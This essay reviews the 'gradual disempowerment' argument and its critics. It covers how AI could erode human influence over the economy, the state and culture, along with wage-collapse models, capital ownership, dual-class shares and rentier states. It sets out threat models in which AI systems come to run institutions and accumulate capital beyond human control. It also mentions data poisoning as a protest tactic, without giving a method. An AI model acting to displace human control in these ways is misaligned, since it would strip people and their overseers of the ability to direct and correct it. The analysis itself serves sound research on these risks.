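Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but steer less and less. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to secure even basic needs. Each outcome takes a different form in each of the three systems:

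| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live on dividends or state payments while most activity serves AI operations | People cannot afford necessities that use land and energy, although entertainment is cheap |
| State | Elections continue, but AI systems draft and apply much of the law | Officials treat human involvement as a security risk, and citizens cannot follow the rules |
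| Culture | Human art flourishes as a small part of a much larger culture | Ideas that harm people spread without needing human believers |

The paper treats these mainly as milder and more extreme versions of the same change. Whether the first leads to the second depends on what becomes scarce. As an invented example, suppose people earn all of an economy's income, 100 units, and every buyer spends the same fraction of income on land. Later the economy has grown to 10,000 units, and people's share has fallen to 5%, or 500 units. If the prices of manufactured goods have not changed, people can buy five times as many. But the price of land has risen a hundredfold along with total spending, so people who once had all the land can now afford only 5% of it. If feeding everyone takes 10% of the land, some people go hungry despite the economy's growth.

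The amount of income people have determines how much they can buy of most things, but for anything in fixed supply, such as land, their share of total income matters instead. Better farming would reduce the land people need, and a law reserving land for them would take it off the market. But a population that had grown richer every year could still go from relative to absolute disempowerment without any sudden change in its income.

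Duvenaud described much the same sequence to 80,000 Hours. He expects life to look very good for the average person at first, perhaps for a long time, until the machine economy has doubled often enough for land or power to run short. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked why humans wouldn't have made a deal by then to keep part of the Earth, which is tiny compared with the resources in space. Duvenaud wondered who the deal would be with. He compared humans to monkeys in a forest beside a growing city. The monkeys might be safe if one government ran the city and wanted to protect the forest, but if the city grew one household at a time, somebody would always have a reason to take the next bit of forest.

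When Kulveit and colleagues announced their paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett commented that a gradual and peaceful loss of relative power might be good from an impartial ethical point of view. He added that groups often lose relative power as economies grow, and that most people do not regret that the Industrial Revolution weakened the aristocracy. Duvenaud uses the aristocrats as a warning, because they owned the land and had the political connections but still missed most of the new wealth. Both readings can be right. However, the aristocrats lost influence to other people, while humanity might lose it to machines, so the comparison is reassuring only to someone who thinks the machines' gains would count in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues consider even a comfortable disempowerment an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends of its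 own choosing.

### Why people would be replaced

The prediction of drift assumes that institutions will come to depend less on people. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect this in each system, most of them about cost, competition, control or convenience.

Training a human expert takes years, whereas a developer can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power and run it day and night. The law widens the gap, because employers must pay minimum wages, social contributions and safety costs for people but face few such rules for AI. In the earlier example, an employer kept workers who earned 60 when the machine cost 65. If the law adds 12 to the cost of employing each worker, the total rises to 72 and the machine becomes the cheaper option.

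Competition then puts institutions that are slow to automate at a disadvantage. A company that insists on human review of every decision may lose to one that does not, and a government that relies on human planners and soldiers may fall behind its rivals. Governments also have reason to automate because human officials can take bribes, build their own power bases or refuse orders out of conscience, while AI systems fully controlled by their owners would not.

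Individuals turn to AI because it is convenient. AI companions, for example, can offer more patience and affection than most people get from one another. Once a large part of conversation, news and entertainment passes through AI, people who don't use it lose touch with everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the way people already need lawyers to deal with the legal system.

In these cases people act for ordinary reasons, and nobody has to want the overall result. Kulveit and colleagues add that those who resist the pressure will eventually lose out to those who give in. They do not say how long a protected profession, a regulated industry or a large and secure country could hold out, though competition is much weaker in some fields than in others.

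### Why one system may not correct another

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that the three systems would keep one another in check, even though governments regulate companies, public opinion restrains governments, and voters can punish both.

Influence between systems can serve human values or work against them. A healthy system could use its influence to repair a failing one, but the failing system can use the same routes to influence the healthy one. Money can pay for a public health campaign or for lobbying against one. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to shape government policy and public attitudes to smoking. States have used their control of information to justify seizing their citizens' property, and cultural movements have justified legal discrimination.

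Some of these checks also depend on people in less obvious ways. A strong stigma can cripple an industry because decent people refuse to work in it. If the industry can staff itself with capable AI, public disapproval may have no effect on it, even if that disapproval is as strong as ever.

**Using one system to restrain another shifts the burden.** Suppose AI takes over most jobs, and the government taxes the AI companies and pays everybody an income. The payments make up for the lost wages, so nobody is poorer. In the table below, which again uses invented numbers, a citizen has 70 to spend before and after the change.

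| | Living on wages | Living on state payments |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings from work | 100 | 0 |
| Tax paid to the state | 30 | 0 |
| Payment from the state | 0 | 70 |
| Income to spend | 70 | 70 |
| What the state loses if the citizen stops cooperating | 30 | Nothing |
| What the citizen loses if the state stops cooperating | Public services | All 70, and public services |

In the wage economy, the state needs the citizen's taxes, so it has a reason to keep her productive and reasonably content. In the payment economy, she costs the state 70 and contributes nothing, while she depends on it for her whole income. The state now has leverage over her, because in Emerson's account of power the party that depends less has the advantage. Solving the economic problem has made her more reliant on the government's goodwill when the government has less reason to show it. The companies that own the AI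 have gained the leverage she lost, because the state now depends on them for its revenue.

The example leaves out her vote. Retired people in many democracies live largely on state payments, and politicians still court them, so voting can protect people who do not work, at least while others do and while pensioners have working relatives who would object to seeing them mistreated. Nobody knows whether it would protect a population in which nobody worked. Giving citizens shares in the AI companies instead of payments would make them less dependent on each year's budget, but they would still rely on the state to enforce their ownership.

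Kulveit and colleagues see the same difficulty elsewhere. A government could protect people from manipulative AI culture by controlling what circulates, but that would give it power over the opinions voters use to judge it. Giving individuals more direct power over the government would guard against this, but it would also leave the government more exposed to whatever was manipulating the voters.

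Technology companies lobby against rules that would reduce their profits, states race one another to develop AI, and some people with AI partners campaign to reduce the stigma. These pressures all push towards more reliance on AI, so the three systems are likely to drift together. Suppose each had a 30% chance of drifting badly. If the chances were independent, all three would fail only about 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027), and there would nearly always be a healthy system left to help. If a single cause drove all three, the chance of all of them failing could be as high as 30%.

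These reasons show that checks and balances *can* fail, and Kulveit and colleagues mostly word them that way. Moving a burden from one institution to another is sometimes an improvement, since a government with working courts may handle it better than a market would.

### Low influence now and permanent loss

Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible" in both versions of the paper, and they state in their summary that it would be global and permanent. Their main reason is that societies normally correct their mistakes through the same institutions that would be weakening. They add that people might not be able to recognise some of the harm in advance. Duvenaud compared this to a turkey that takes each daily meal from the farmer as further evidence that he has its interests at heart.

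*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki, October 2026) separates two quantities that arguments of this kind tend to merge: *H*, the influence people have at a given time, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence, and *Q*, the probability that people will avoid permanently losing their influence, given that some dangerous process is under way. The paper uses *H* as shorthand rather than a measurement, because there is no agreed way to score influence or account for its uneven distribution among people.

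A low *H* does not imply a low *Q*. An occupied nation may have almost no influence over its own affairs and still have good prospects of recovery, if its people remember how to govern themselves and have allies abroad. Enfeeblement matters here because it threatens recovery. A prosperous public that officials still consult may have an *H* of 0.7 and a low *Q*, if the last people able to run the courts, the army and the power grid without AI are about to retire.

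Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that a society's failure to recover by some date does not show that it never will. They outline a gradual path to permanent disempowerment in which people transfer important authority to AI, their influence wears away, and the realistic means of restoring it disappear. Only then is the loss permanent, and each step needs its own argument.

The 2025 paper is strong on two parts of that outline, the transfer of authority and the loss of influence, but much thinner on the disappearance of any way back. Its strongest support for that step is its discussion of force. Revolt has been the last resort of people whose government ignored them, and AI could let a state predict unrest and suppress it with machines that never refuse an order. This applies only to states that automate most of their security forces and keep control of them.

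The fall of a regime restores ordinary people's influence only if its successor needs them. A general who seized power in 1800 needed soldiers, who could ask for something in return, but a general with an automated army would have nobody to bargain with. This is a good reason to fear that the loss of influence would last, even though, as Duvenaud himself told 80,000 Hours, empires have often tried to fix their values in place and have always failed. The argument depends, however, on the claim that rulers paid attention to people because they needed them.

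### Whether people would notice and resist

In August 2026, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticised the argument on different grounds in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He also criticised a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller AI harms accumulate until society collapses. He had three main objections, all about what the scenarios leave out.

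Jedlička argues that the scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. In them, companies that replace workers grow richer, use the money to win friendlier laws, and replace more workers. He thinks there should also be counteracting feedback, in which replaced workers grow angry, organise and force companies or governments to slow down. He also finds almost no conflict in the scenarios and no groups acting together, so the public looks on while society slides towards disaster. He attributes both faults to technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adapts.

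Jedlička uses history to show that people resist new technologies as well as adapt to them. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Political choices can also fix the path of a technology for a long time. Parliament settled the British dispute over the width of railway tracks with the Gauge Act of 1846, and Jedlička notes that such choices often last more because of sunk costs and habit than technical merit. By the same reasoning, a law requiring human judges or doctors might survive even if machines were cheaper. He also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union and China restraining AI in ways the United States does not, which is hard to reconcile with a global, permanent loss.

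Jedlička's most original claim is that beliefs about AI could change the future by prompting people to act before the feared technology arrives. Similarly, a bank can fail because its customers believe it will and rush to withdraw their money. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such anticipation is strong enough to redirect the development of AI. On this view, a widely believed warning of gradual disempowerment might help prevent it.

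The charge of determinism only partly fits, because the 2025 argument relies on competition between firms and between states, which is a social force. Kulveit and colleagues cite an article by the political scientist Allan Dafoe for the idea that economic and military rivalry limits what societies can do in the long run, even if everyone is free to make uncompetitive choices for a while. Jedlička cites the same article to define determinism. Their disagreement is about how tightly competition constrains societies.

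On conflict, Jedlička has the better case. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and whether institutions would check one another, but only to explain how those safeguards might fail. Their reply to the objection is that every means of resistance is itself under pressure:

- Strikes lose force when employers have machines to turn to.
- Boycotts lose force as households account for less of total spending.
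- Votes matter less if wealthy AI companies can shape both policy and opinion, and if AI helps governments to influence what people believe.
- Protest is easier for a government to contain when AI can predict it.
- Restrictive laws attract more evasion the more profit they forbid, and a country that keeps them may fall behind others.

Duvenaud goes further and expects resistance to speed up the loss. If 30% or 40% of people had no job and lived on state payments, he argues, activism for a larger payment would be their only way to get ahead. They would have unlimited time for it, and no government could tolerate so much disruption, so even well-meaning leaders would restrict protest. People would also have fewer tools for disobedience. Canadian truckers who opposed a COVID vaccine rule drove to the capital and sounded their horns there for weeks, but Duvenaud remarked that in future nobody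 will have a big truck.

Wiblin saw a tension in this, because people would be losing power just when they had more time and ability than ever to make trouble. Duvenaud agreed, and said their strength as activists would provoke the crackdown. If he is right, the corrective feedback that Jedlička wants to add would instead strengthen the harmful kind. But Duvenaud's prediction depends on international competition being too fierce for governments to give in to their citizens, and Wiblin was not convinced it would be. Governments faced with large protest movements have often made concessions.

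Recent resistance to AI offers evidence for both sides. Jedlička cites a 2026 news report by Claburn on people trying to sabotage AI by data poisoning, or planting corrupted material where developers will collect it to train their models. He also mentions hunger strikes in 2025 and the 2023 strike in which the Writers Guild of America, the American screenwriters' union, demanded rules on the use of AI. He admits that the protests so far are too small to stop the spread of AI.

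Each of these methods uses a different kind of power. Screenwriters could strike effectively because studios still needed their scripts. Data poisoning works because developers still train their models on what people publish, so it also relies on a form of leverage, and it will weaken if developers find cleaner sources. A hunger striker depends on other people caring whether she lives, which does not require her to be economically useful. The 2025 paper covers this last kind of power the least.

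People may also organise in AI's favour. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI loyalists" whose income depends on the industry, facing a movement of radicals who want to stop it. Duvenaud had already seen a small example in August 2025, when OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o at the launch of GPT-5 and gave way after an outcry from users who had formed strong attachments to the older model. Adding conflict to the scenario therefore does not guarantee that most of the anger will be in favour of human control.

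Both sides leave open whether people's resistance would succeed, particularly once they are no longer needed. Jedlička shows that people will probably resist, but he does not explain why they would win. The machine-breakers lost, and he concedes that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived and that a suppressed uprising could entrench the existing order for decades. He also leaves it to later research to determine when each of his mechanisms would be decisive.

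Kulveit and colleagues do not say how fast any of this would happen. Strikes, votes and protests all work now. If people recognise the danger while those tools still work, they could use them to secure lasting protections, and it would no longer matter if the tools weakened later. If the tools fail first, Jedlička's resisters will have little power beyond their numbers. Duvenaud described the problem to 80,000 Hours as a race between two changes. People have a lot of influence today but are bad at coordinating, and AI should make coordination easier while it reduces their influence. He does not know which change will come first.

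### Duvenaud's estimate

Late in the same interview, Wiblin asked how likely a terrible outcome was and how the risk split between sudden and gradual loss of control. Duvenaud put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%, meaning a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, whether or not everyone is dead. He did not divide the figure, so it covers sudden takeovers as well as gradual disempowerment and is weak evidence about the 2025 argument.

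He thinks the two risks overlap, and that the most likely future begins with some gradual disempowerment, as armies automate and citizens lose their connection to the state, and ends with a faster event such as a coup or a failure to align AI. That is close to Christiano's position, in which a slow loss of control leads up to a takeover. The paper makes the stronger and less expected claim that people could lose control even without the fast event.

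The estimate also depends heavily on values. Duvenaud said his figure would fall to perhaps 5% or 10% if he counted a future of thriving, competing machines as good. He tentatively thinks competition will probably win and would by default replace humans with something that cares about growth and little else that people care about. Someone who accepted all his predictions but shared Barnett's ethics could therefore be quite optimistic.

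Duvenaud gave these numbers with little confidence. He said it was wide open whether competition or a single global power would win in the end, and that nobody should take his answer very seriously. He also called himself an amateur in the social sciences and said he had come on the podcast partly to provoke economists, historians and sociologists into doing a better job.

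## Whether economic influence depends on work

The claim that institutions serve people because they need people should be easiest to test in the economy, since statisticians already record what people contribute and what they receive. In the 2025 argument, people influence the economy as workers and consumers, and most consumers get their money from work. If AI did the work instead, most people would lose their influence as workers and much of their influence as consumers.

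Drago and Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse*, add that markets have a reason to invest in people who are both buyers and producers.

Kulveit and colleagues support the claim with two figures. US consumer spending is fairly stable at about 70% of GDP, and the labour share, the part of national income paid to people for their work, has stayed near 60% for over a century.

The first figure comes from splitting GDP by who buys the output, and the second from splitting it by who receives the income. Out of every $100 of GDP, households buy about $70, and workers receive about $60. Most of the remaining income goes to the owners of land, buildings and companies. Even if workers spent everything they earned, at least $10 of household spending would have to come from other sources, such as dividends, rent or borrowing.

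The figures also depend on what statisticians count. Consumer spending includes medical care that insurers and government programmes buy for patients. The 60% labour share comes from the Penn World Table, a database that covers the whole economy and estimates how much of self-employed people's income is pay for work. A narrower measure from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, for businesses outside farming, has fallen by several percentage points since about 2000, so the labour share has been less stable than the single figure suggests.

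Even so, labor's share of income has remained large through a great deal of automation. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a podcast conversation with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, one speaker called it "incredibly surprising" that workers still receive over 60% of income after the Industrial Revolution. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do every task people can.) This history is the best reason to doubt that AI will be different.

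Kulveit and colleagues answer with an argument from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2018). Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved into more complex ones. A calculator did the arithmetic, for example, but someone still had to know which sum to do. AI may be able to do both, which would leave people without more complex tasks to move into.

### Why wages might rise and then collapse

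Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a chart in which wages rise, then collapse before machines have taken over every task. They based the chart on a model from Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), which divides all human work into very small tasks and orders them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Adding up a spreadsheet comes early in the order, while walking over uneven ground comes much later, although people find it easy. As technology improves, machines can do tasks further along in the order.

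Korinek and Suh treat new jobs as new combinations of old tasks, so new jobs are subject to automation too. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI systems, decides what she wants, writes a request, reads the answer and judges it. People did all of this before the job existed.

The economy in the model needs every task, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for a shortage of another. As an example, suppose there is 1 unit of human labour and 10 units of machine capacity, and that a unit of either gets the same amount done on any task both can do. Let Φ be the fraction of tasks that machines can do. With a moderate difficulty of substitution between tasks (an elasticity of 0.5), Korinek and Suh's equations reduce to

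output = 1 / (Φ²/10 + (1 − Φ)²)

wage = output² × (1 − Φ)²

| Tasks machines can do | Machine effort per automated task | Human effort per remaining task | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 20 | 2 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 14.3 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 12.5 | 5 | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.1 | 10 | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
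| 91% | 11 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 9% |

Automation raises wages at first, because machines do the automated tasks in abundance and the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck, so employers pay more for them. Once machines can do about 70% of tasks, people crowd into so few of the remaining ones that their work stops being scarce. At 10/11, or about 91%, an extra hour of human work is worth no more than an extra hour of machine time. By then the wage has fallen by almost four-fifths from its peak, even though 9% of tasks still need a person and output is eleven times what it was. Korinek and Suh's own example makes tasks harder to substitute for one another, so wages rise for longer, until machines can do about 83% of tasks, and then fall by about 85%.

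The table assumes a fixed number of machines, but in real economies that number changes. Automation makes machines more profitable, so investors build more of them, which makes human work scarce again. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as depending on a race between automation and investment. If investment always kept up instantly, wages would rise until machines could do the last task, then drop all at once.

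The result also depends on whether the tasks run out. Korinek and Suh simulated four cases:

- If some tasks always remain beyond machines, and automation proceeds at a steady pace, wages rise indefinitely at roughly the rate of the past century.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise for a time and then collapse. The chart in the 2025 paper resembles this case.
- If machines can do everything within 5 years, the collapse comes sooner.
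- If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, wages collapse and later recover as investment catches up.

Korinek concluded from the last case, in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), that wages may fall if automation moves too quickly, even if it is never complete. A society could also decide to keep some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. Korinek and Suh found that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing after full automation became possible. The wage collapse is therefore a forecast of what happens if nobody intervenes, and the timing in each scenario is an assumption of their model.

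Workers in this model can be badly paid and still be indispensable as a group, which gives them leverage if they can organise almost everyone. Suppose machines can do 95% of tasks in the example above. The tasks that only people can do occupy 55% of the workforce, and the other 45% work alongside machines at jobs the machines could do. If that 45% walked out, output would fall only by the amount of their wages. But if everybody walked out, output would fall to zero, because nothing can be produced without the last 5% of tasks. Once machines could do every task, even a total walkout would reduce output only by the amount saved in wages.

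Real firms might redesign their products to avoid the tasks that only people could do, so this overstates how long a general strike would stay effective. Still, wages measure what one more worker is worth, while leverage in the 2025 argument depends on what it would cost to do without workers altogether.

### What job figures can show

Job and wage statistics could easily miss early signs of such a change. A firm that expects software to do a junior analyst's work can save money by leaving the post empty. The statistics then record no layoff, but someone trying to start a career loses an opportunity.

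Wages could mislead as well, because in the worked example they are still rising when machines can do two-thirds of all tasks. The labour share gives an earlier warning, since it falls from the start in the table above. But it can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as companies moving work abroad or facing less competition. Neither measure would show the leverage workers lose when a firm could replace them but has not yet done so.

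### Whether owning capital can replace working

If AI eventually takes over nearly all paid work, people might still keep their economic influence by owning the machines. Wiblin put it to Duvenaud that if people own and operate all the AI, the profits flow back to them, making them richer and in a sense more powerful than ever. Shareholders would choose what to fund, and their spending would give companies a reason to keep pleasing human customers.

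Christiano, in *Machine intelligence and capital*, described a simple model in which the world produces next year's resources mostly from this year's, so whoever controls resources now will control whatever they produce. He called the model untenable as an account of the past, but thought there was a good chance that AI would change this. In that case, the distribution of resources soon after human-level AI could have very long-lasting effects.

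Until now, money has not reliably bought talent. Rudolf Laine's *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) gives the example of Blue Origin, which Jeff Bezos started two years before Elon Musk started SpaceX. Bezos gave Blue Origin much more money than SpaceX had for most of its history, but SpaceX is far ahead. Talented people are rare, hard to identify and often committed to a mission that a salary can't replace. After AGI, an investor who finds an AI that is a brilliant researcher can run more copies of it, so Laine expects money to become much better at producing results.

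People who own a great deal would be protected, but Laine points out that most people's power comes from their labour, which would lose its value. He also thinks that outsiders would lose their main way of rising, since founders, scientists and writers have typically begun with talent and little money. In his best case, the world resembles a richer and more unequal Norway, where everybody lives well on the income from machines and hardly anyone can change anything.

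### The landed aristocracy as a precedent

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, doubts that even capital owners would keep their position. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small class of landowners held most of the capital in nearly every society and dominated its politics. Industry needed enormous investment, which should have favored them, yet within one or two hundred years they had become minor players, in some countries without violence. Millidge gives five reasons for this decline and expects each to apply to people who own capital when AI takes over the economy.

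Millidge's first reason is that the valuable kind of capital changed from farmland to factories and railways, and owning land did not automatically give anyone shares in a steel mill. The next valuable asset might be something that hardly anyone owns today. The second reason is that nobody can really guard against this by buying a little of everything. Index funds mostly hold companies that are already large, whereas much of the growth in a period of upheaval comes from new firms that ordinary investors cannot buy.

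The third reason is that owners cannot collect all the value their capital creates. If investors lend to AI-run firms at the market rate of 10%, a firm that earns 15% on the money keeps the difference and can build up capital of its own. To prevent this, lenders would have to know in advance what every project would earn, which is hardest when the technology is new. Landlords could set tenant farmers' rent to take nearly all the surplus because they knew roughly what each field would yield.

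The fourth reason is that small losses compound. If the original owners lose 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of investment, they have about half of it left after 69 rounds. If they lose half each round, which Millidge thinks is closer to what happens to established owners today, they have about 3% left after five. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter. The fifth reason is that investors have little control over a company's managers, who know the company better and care about it more. AI managers would have an even larger advantage.

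The compounding argument is less conclusive than it looks because it assumes that people never regain any of the share they lose. AI-run firms might pay rent on people's land, taxes, or fees for services they prefer a person to provide. If people lost 1% of their share in each round and gained 0.25% of the machines' share, their share would settle at a fifth of the economy (0.25 / 1.25). They would no longer be dominant but would still be a large economic force.

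The argument also depends on AI systems being able to own property. The share that landlords lost went to industrialists, who were other people. Current law does not let AI systems own property, as one of Millidge's readers pointed out, so a similar loss might instead enrich the founders and managers of AI companies. That would be power concentration, in which a few people gain at the expense of the rest. Millidge's remedy fits this point, since he would prevent AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves without human control. He sees little commercial reason to build them.

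Another reader objected that the comparison would fail if AI were well aligned. If aristocrats had owned a third of all capital, and a third of the industrialists and workers had been wholly devoted to making them richer, the aristocrats would probably have kept their third. An AI system might be loyal to its shareholders in a way that factory owners were not loyal to the landlords.

The history is disputed too. Some readers replied that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others answered that this counts only the families who survived, and leaves out the French royal house and the many nobles who lost their estates to revolutions or land reforms. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), which uses probate records to reassess the fortunes of British hereditary peers, notes that earlier historians blamed the peers' decline on their reliance on rents, lavish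 spending, disdain for commerce and a fall in the value of farmland from the 1870s. A careful investor could avoid several of these problems. The fall in land values also came about a century after British industrialisation began.

Land could also change hands through the law. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, an online discussion of the French Revolution, compares the nobles' losses by force with an imagined case in which some nobles made the kingdom's laws and finances so complicated that they could take the others' wealth through due process. Owners who did not understand an economy run by AI could lose their wealth either way.

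Duvenaud also uses the aristocracy as a precedent, but he claimed less for it when Wiblin pressed him. He thought that humans who legally owned a vast machine economy, but neither produced anything nor made the decisions, might find that nobody respected their property rights. He called this one of the fuzzier parts of his account and said he had no conclusive argument against people collecting a small rent forever. Because the economy would be so large, even a small rent might pay for a very comfortable life.

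Millidge and Laine disagree about whether the fortunes of today's owners would last, but most people have few investments and would lose their main source of economic influence either way. Millidge also expects people to live much better than they do now during a transition lasting decades or centuries, while their share of the economy shrinks.

### Receiving income without having control

Ownership usually includes a right to some of the profits and a right to vote on how the company is run, but a company can sell the first without the second. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, did this when it went public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the five classes of stock in the company's October filing. The public can buy Class A shares, which have one vote each. A company owned by the seven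 co-founders holds a single Class F share, which has 50.1% of the vote on almost everything and no right to profits. Another single share lets the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the board. According to the filing, Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote, "regardless of how they vote".

Many investors accepted these terms. When its offering closed on 20 November, Anthropic had sold 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic 2026). In the United States, 41% of the companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with two classes have also outperformed comparable stocks in their first three years, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Buyers could therefore do well financially while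 having almost no say in how the companies were run.

A small investor in an ordinary company has almost no say either, so the difference matters most for large holders such as pension funds. The case shows that people can own the companies that build AI without directing them, which weakens Wiblin's suggestion that profits would make people more powerful. It is not an example of machines taking control, because control at Anthropic has gone to founders and trustees.

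*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) uses this distinction to compare plans for sharing the wealth AI might create. A universal basic income gives people cash, but their only control over companies comes through the politicians they elect. A sovereign wealth fund, in which the state owns shares and pays out the returns, adds a shareholder's vote that the state casts for them. Universal basic capital gives citizens their own shares, which pay dividends even if the company moves abroad. Trammell and Ho note that these shares could be voting or non-voting. Shares like Anthropic's Class A would provide the income but very little control.

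Their most extreme proposal would give each citizen some valuable equipment and a switch that could turn it off or destroy it. They admit that this sounds cartoonish and could be dangerous, but it would restore something like a strike, because people could withhold machines after their labour had lost its value. It would also address a weakness of ordinary ownership, which is that owners depend on managers to follow their instructions and courts to enforce them.

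Trammell and Ho are not convinced that people need this much control. Rich countries already support pensioners, disabled people and the destitute, and these payments could continue indefinitely. Taxpayers keep the system going partly by funding the courts that punish anyone who cheats. But they can see why people might want a stronger guarantee than one that depends on the wealthy continuing to enforce the system on one another.

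## Whether states answer to citizens because they need them

Every plan for sharing AI's wealth needs a government to collect taxes, enforce ownership or protect off switches, so each plan is only as reliable as that government's reasons for keeping its word. Kulveit and colleagues think the main reason is that states need their citizens.

A state depends on its people for taxes, for soldiers and police who can refuse orders, and for officials and judges who use their own judgement when they apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken all three kinds of dependence. Oil-rich countries are the closest thing to a test of whether this dependence makes states answer to their citizens.

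### What people can withhold

A government that depends on taxes has a selfish reason to run schools, build roads and keep courts honest. It also needs most people to pay without being forced, since no tax office can investigate everybody. If it collected most of its revenue from a few AI companies instead, it would lose little revenue from a tax strike by everyone else or from letting the schools decline.

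An army drawn from the population may mutiny, and soldiers and police may also refuse a particular order. In August 1991, commanders in Moscow balked when hardliners wanted troops to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. But refusal works only if enough others refuse too. In Beijing in 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The government jailed him and sent in soldiers under other commanders.

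A government could therefore escape this check long before it automated its whole army. Suppose it has 100,000 soldiers and needs 10,000 to put down a protest. The soldiers can stop the crackdown only if more than 90% of them refuse. If machines can do the work of 8,000 soldiers, the government needs only 2,000 willing ones, and more than 98% must refuse.

Armies still need people, even where machines do much of the fighting. Ukraine has built a large part of its defence around drones, yet in April 2024 it lowered the minimum age for conscripting men from 27 to 25.

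No law covers every case, so officials and judges have to use their own judgement. A clerk can overlook a missed deadline, and a police officer can decide that a warning is enough. Kulveit and colleagues think that this human judgement ties states to human values and that a state with AI officials could ignore the consciences of the people who now carry out its policies.

Governments still have good reasons to automate. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister for public tenders and said it would keep them free of corruption. Kulveit and colleagues accept that automated government might reduce crime and petty corruption and improve services.

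From 2015 the Australian government used a simple automated system, which the public nicknamed Robodebt, to demand repayments from welfare recipients without the checks that staff used to make. The system sent unlawful demands to hundreds of thousands of people, and the government gave up the method in 2019 under pressure from a court case. Lawyers and judges corrected the mistake, so the remedy depended on the kind of human judgement the system had removed.

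Human discretion has also done great harm, as when registrars in the American South used it until the 1960s to keep Black citizens off the electoral rolls. Replacing officials with AI therefore makes a state harsher only where the officials are kinder than their instructions.

### Bargains with those who paid and fought

Kulveit and colleagues rely for their history on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European rulers built their states largely by preparing for war. War took money, men and food, and the people who had them could hide them or rebel. Rulers found it easier to bargain than to take these things by force, and the bargains left behind assemblies, courts and rights that later generations could use. As armies grew, ordinary families had more to bargain with.

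The two world wars fit this account fairly well. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, to men from 19 who had served in the war, and to most women over 30. Americans who wanted to lower the voting age to 18 argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote, and they won in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that countries which raised mass armies for the First World War taxed their richest citizens much more heavily afterwards than countries that did not. They attribute this to a demand for fairness, because people thought the rich should have to pay if the poor had to fight.

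Other cases fit badly with the idea that states answer to citizens because they need them. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, in peacetime. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union put millions of men into uniform without giving them political rights. Taxation has not reliably led to representation either. The political scientist John Waterbury found little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had ever led people to demand accountable government. Heavy taxes caused revolts there, especially in the countryside, but the rebels did not ask for democracy.

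Being needed seems to give people something to bargain with, and the outcome then depends on whether they can organise and what they ask for. Kulveit and colleagues also point to South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in education because they needed skilled workers, and democracy followed about two generations later. These cases support the claim that need can lead indirectly to rights. But both governments also received American military support for decades, which complicates this explanation.

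Tilly himself noted that many states that became independent after 1945 got weapons and money from abroad, so their rulers could build strong armies without first bargaining with the population. Scholars of the Middle East were making a similar argument about oil.

### States that live on oil

The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran. A rentier state receives large payments from abroad, such as oil revenue. It becomes independent of its citizens because it can grow without taxing them. Hazem Beblawi added in 1987 that only a few people in such a state produce the wealth, while the majority only distribute or spend it. Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani edited the book that made the idea standard, and scholars summed it up as "no representation without taxation," a reversal of the American revolutionary slogan.

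Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, separated several ways in which oil might protect a ruler:

- Low taxes give people less reason to demand a say in how the government spends its money.
- Generous spending on jobs and favours buys off people who might otherwise press for change.
- A rich government can crowd out or break up independent groups, such as business associations, before they become an opposition.
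- Oil pays for soldiers and police.
- Oil wealth may arrive without the education and skilled work that elsewhere gave people the means to organise.

In the first of these, people lose their bargaining position because the state no longer needs their money, while in several of the others the state uses its money to weaken people or win them over. Both might happen with AI, but only the first is specific to Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

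### AI as a stronger version of oil

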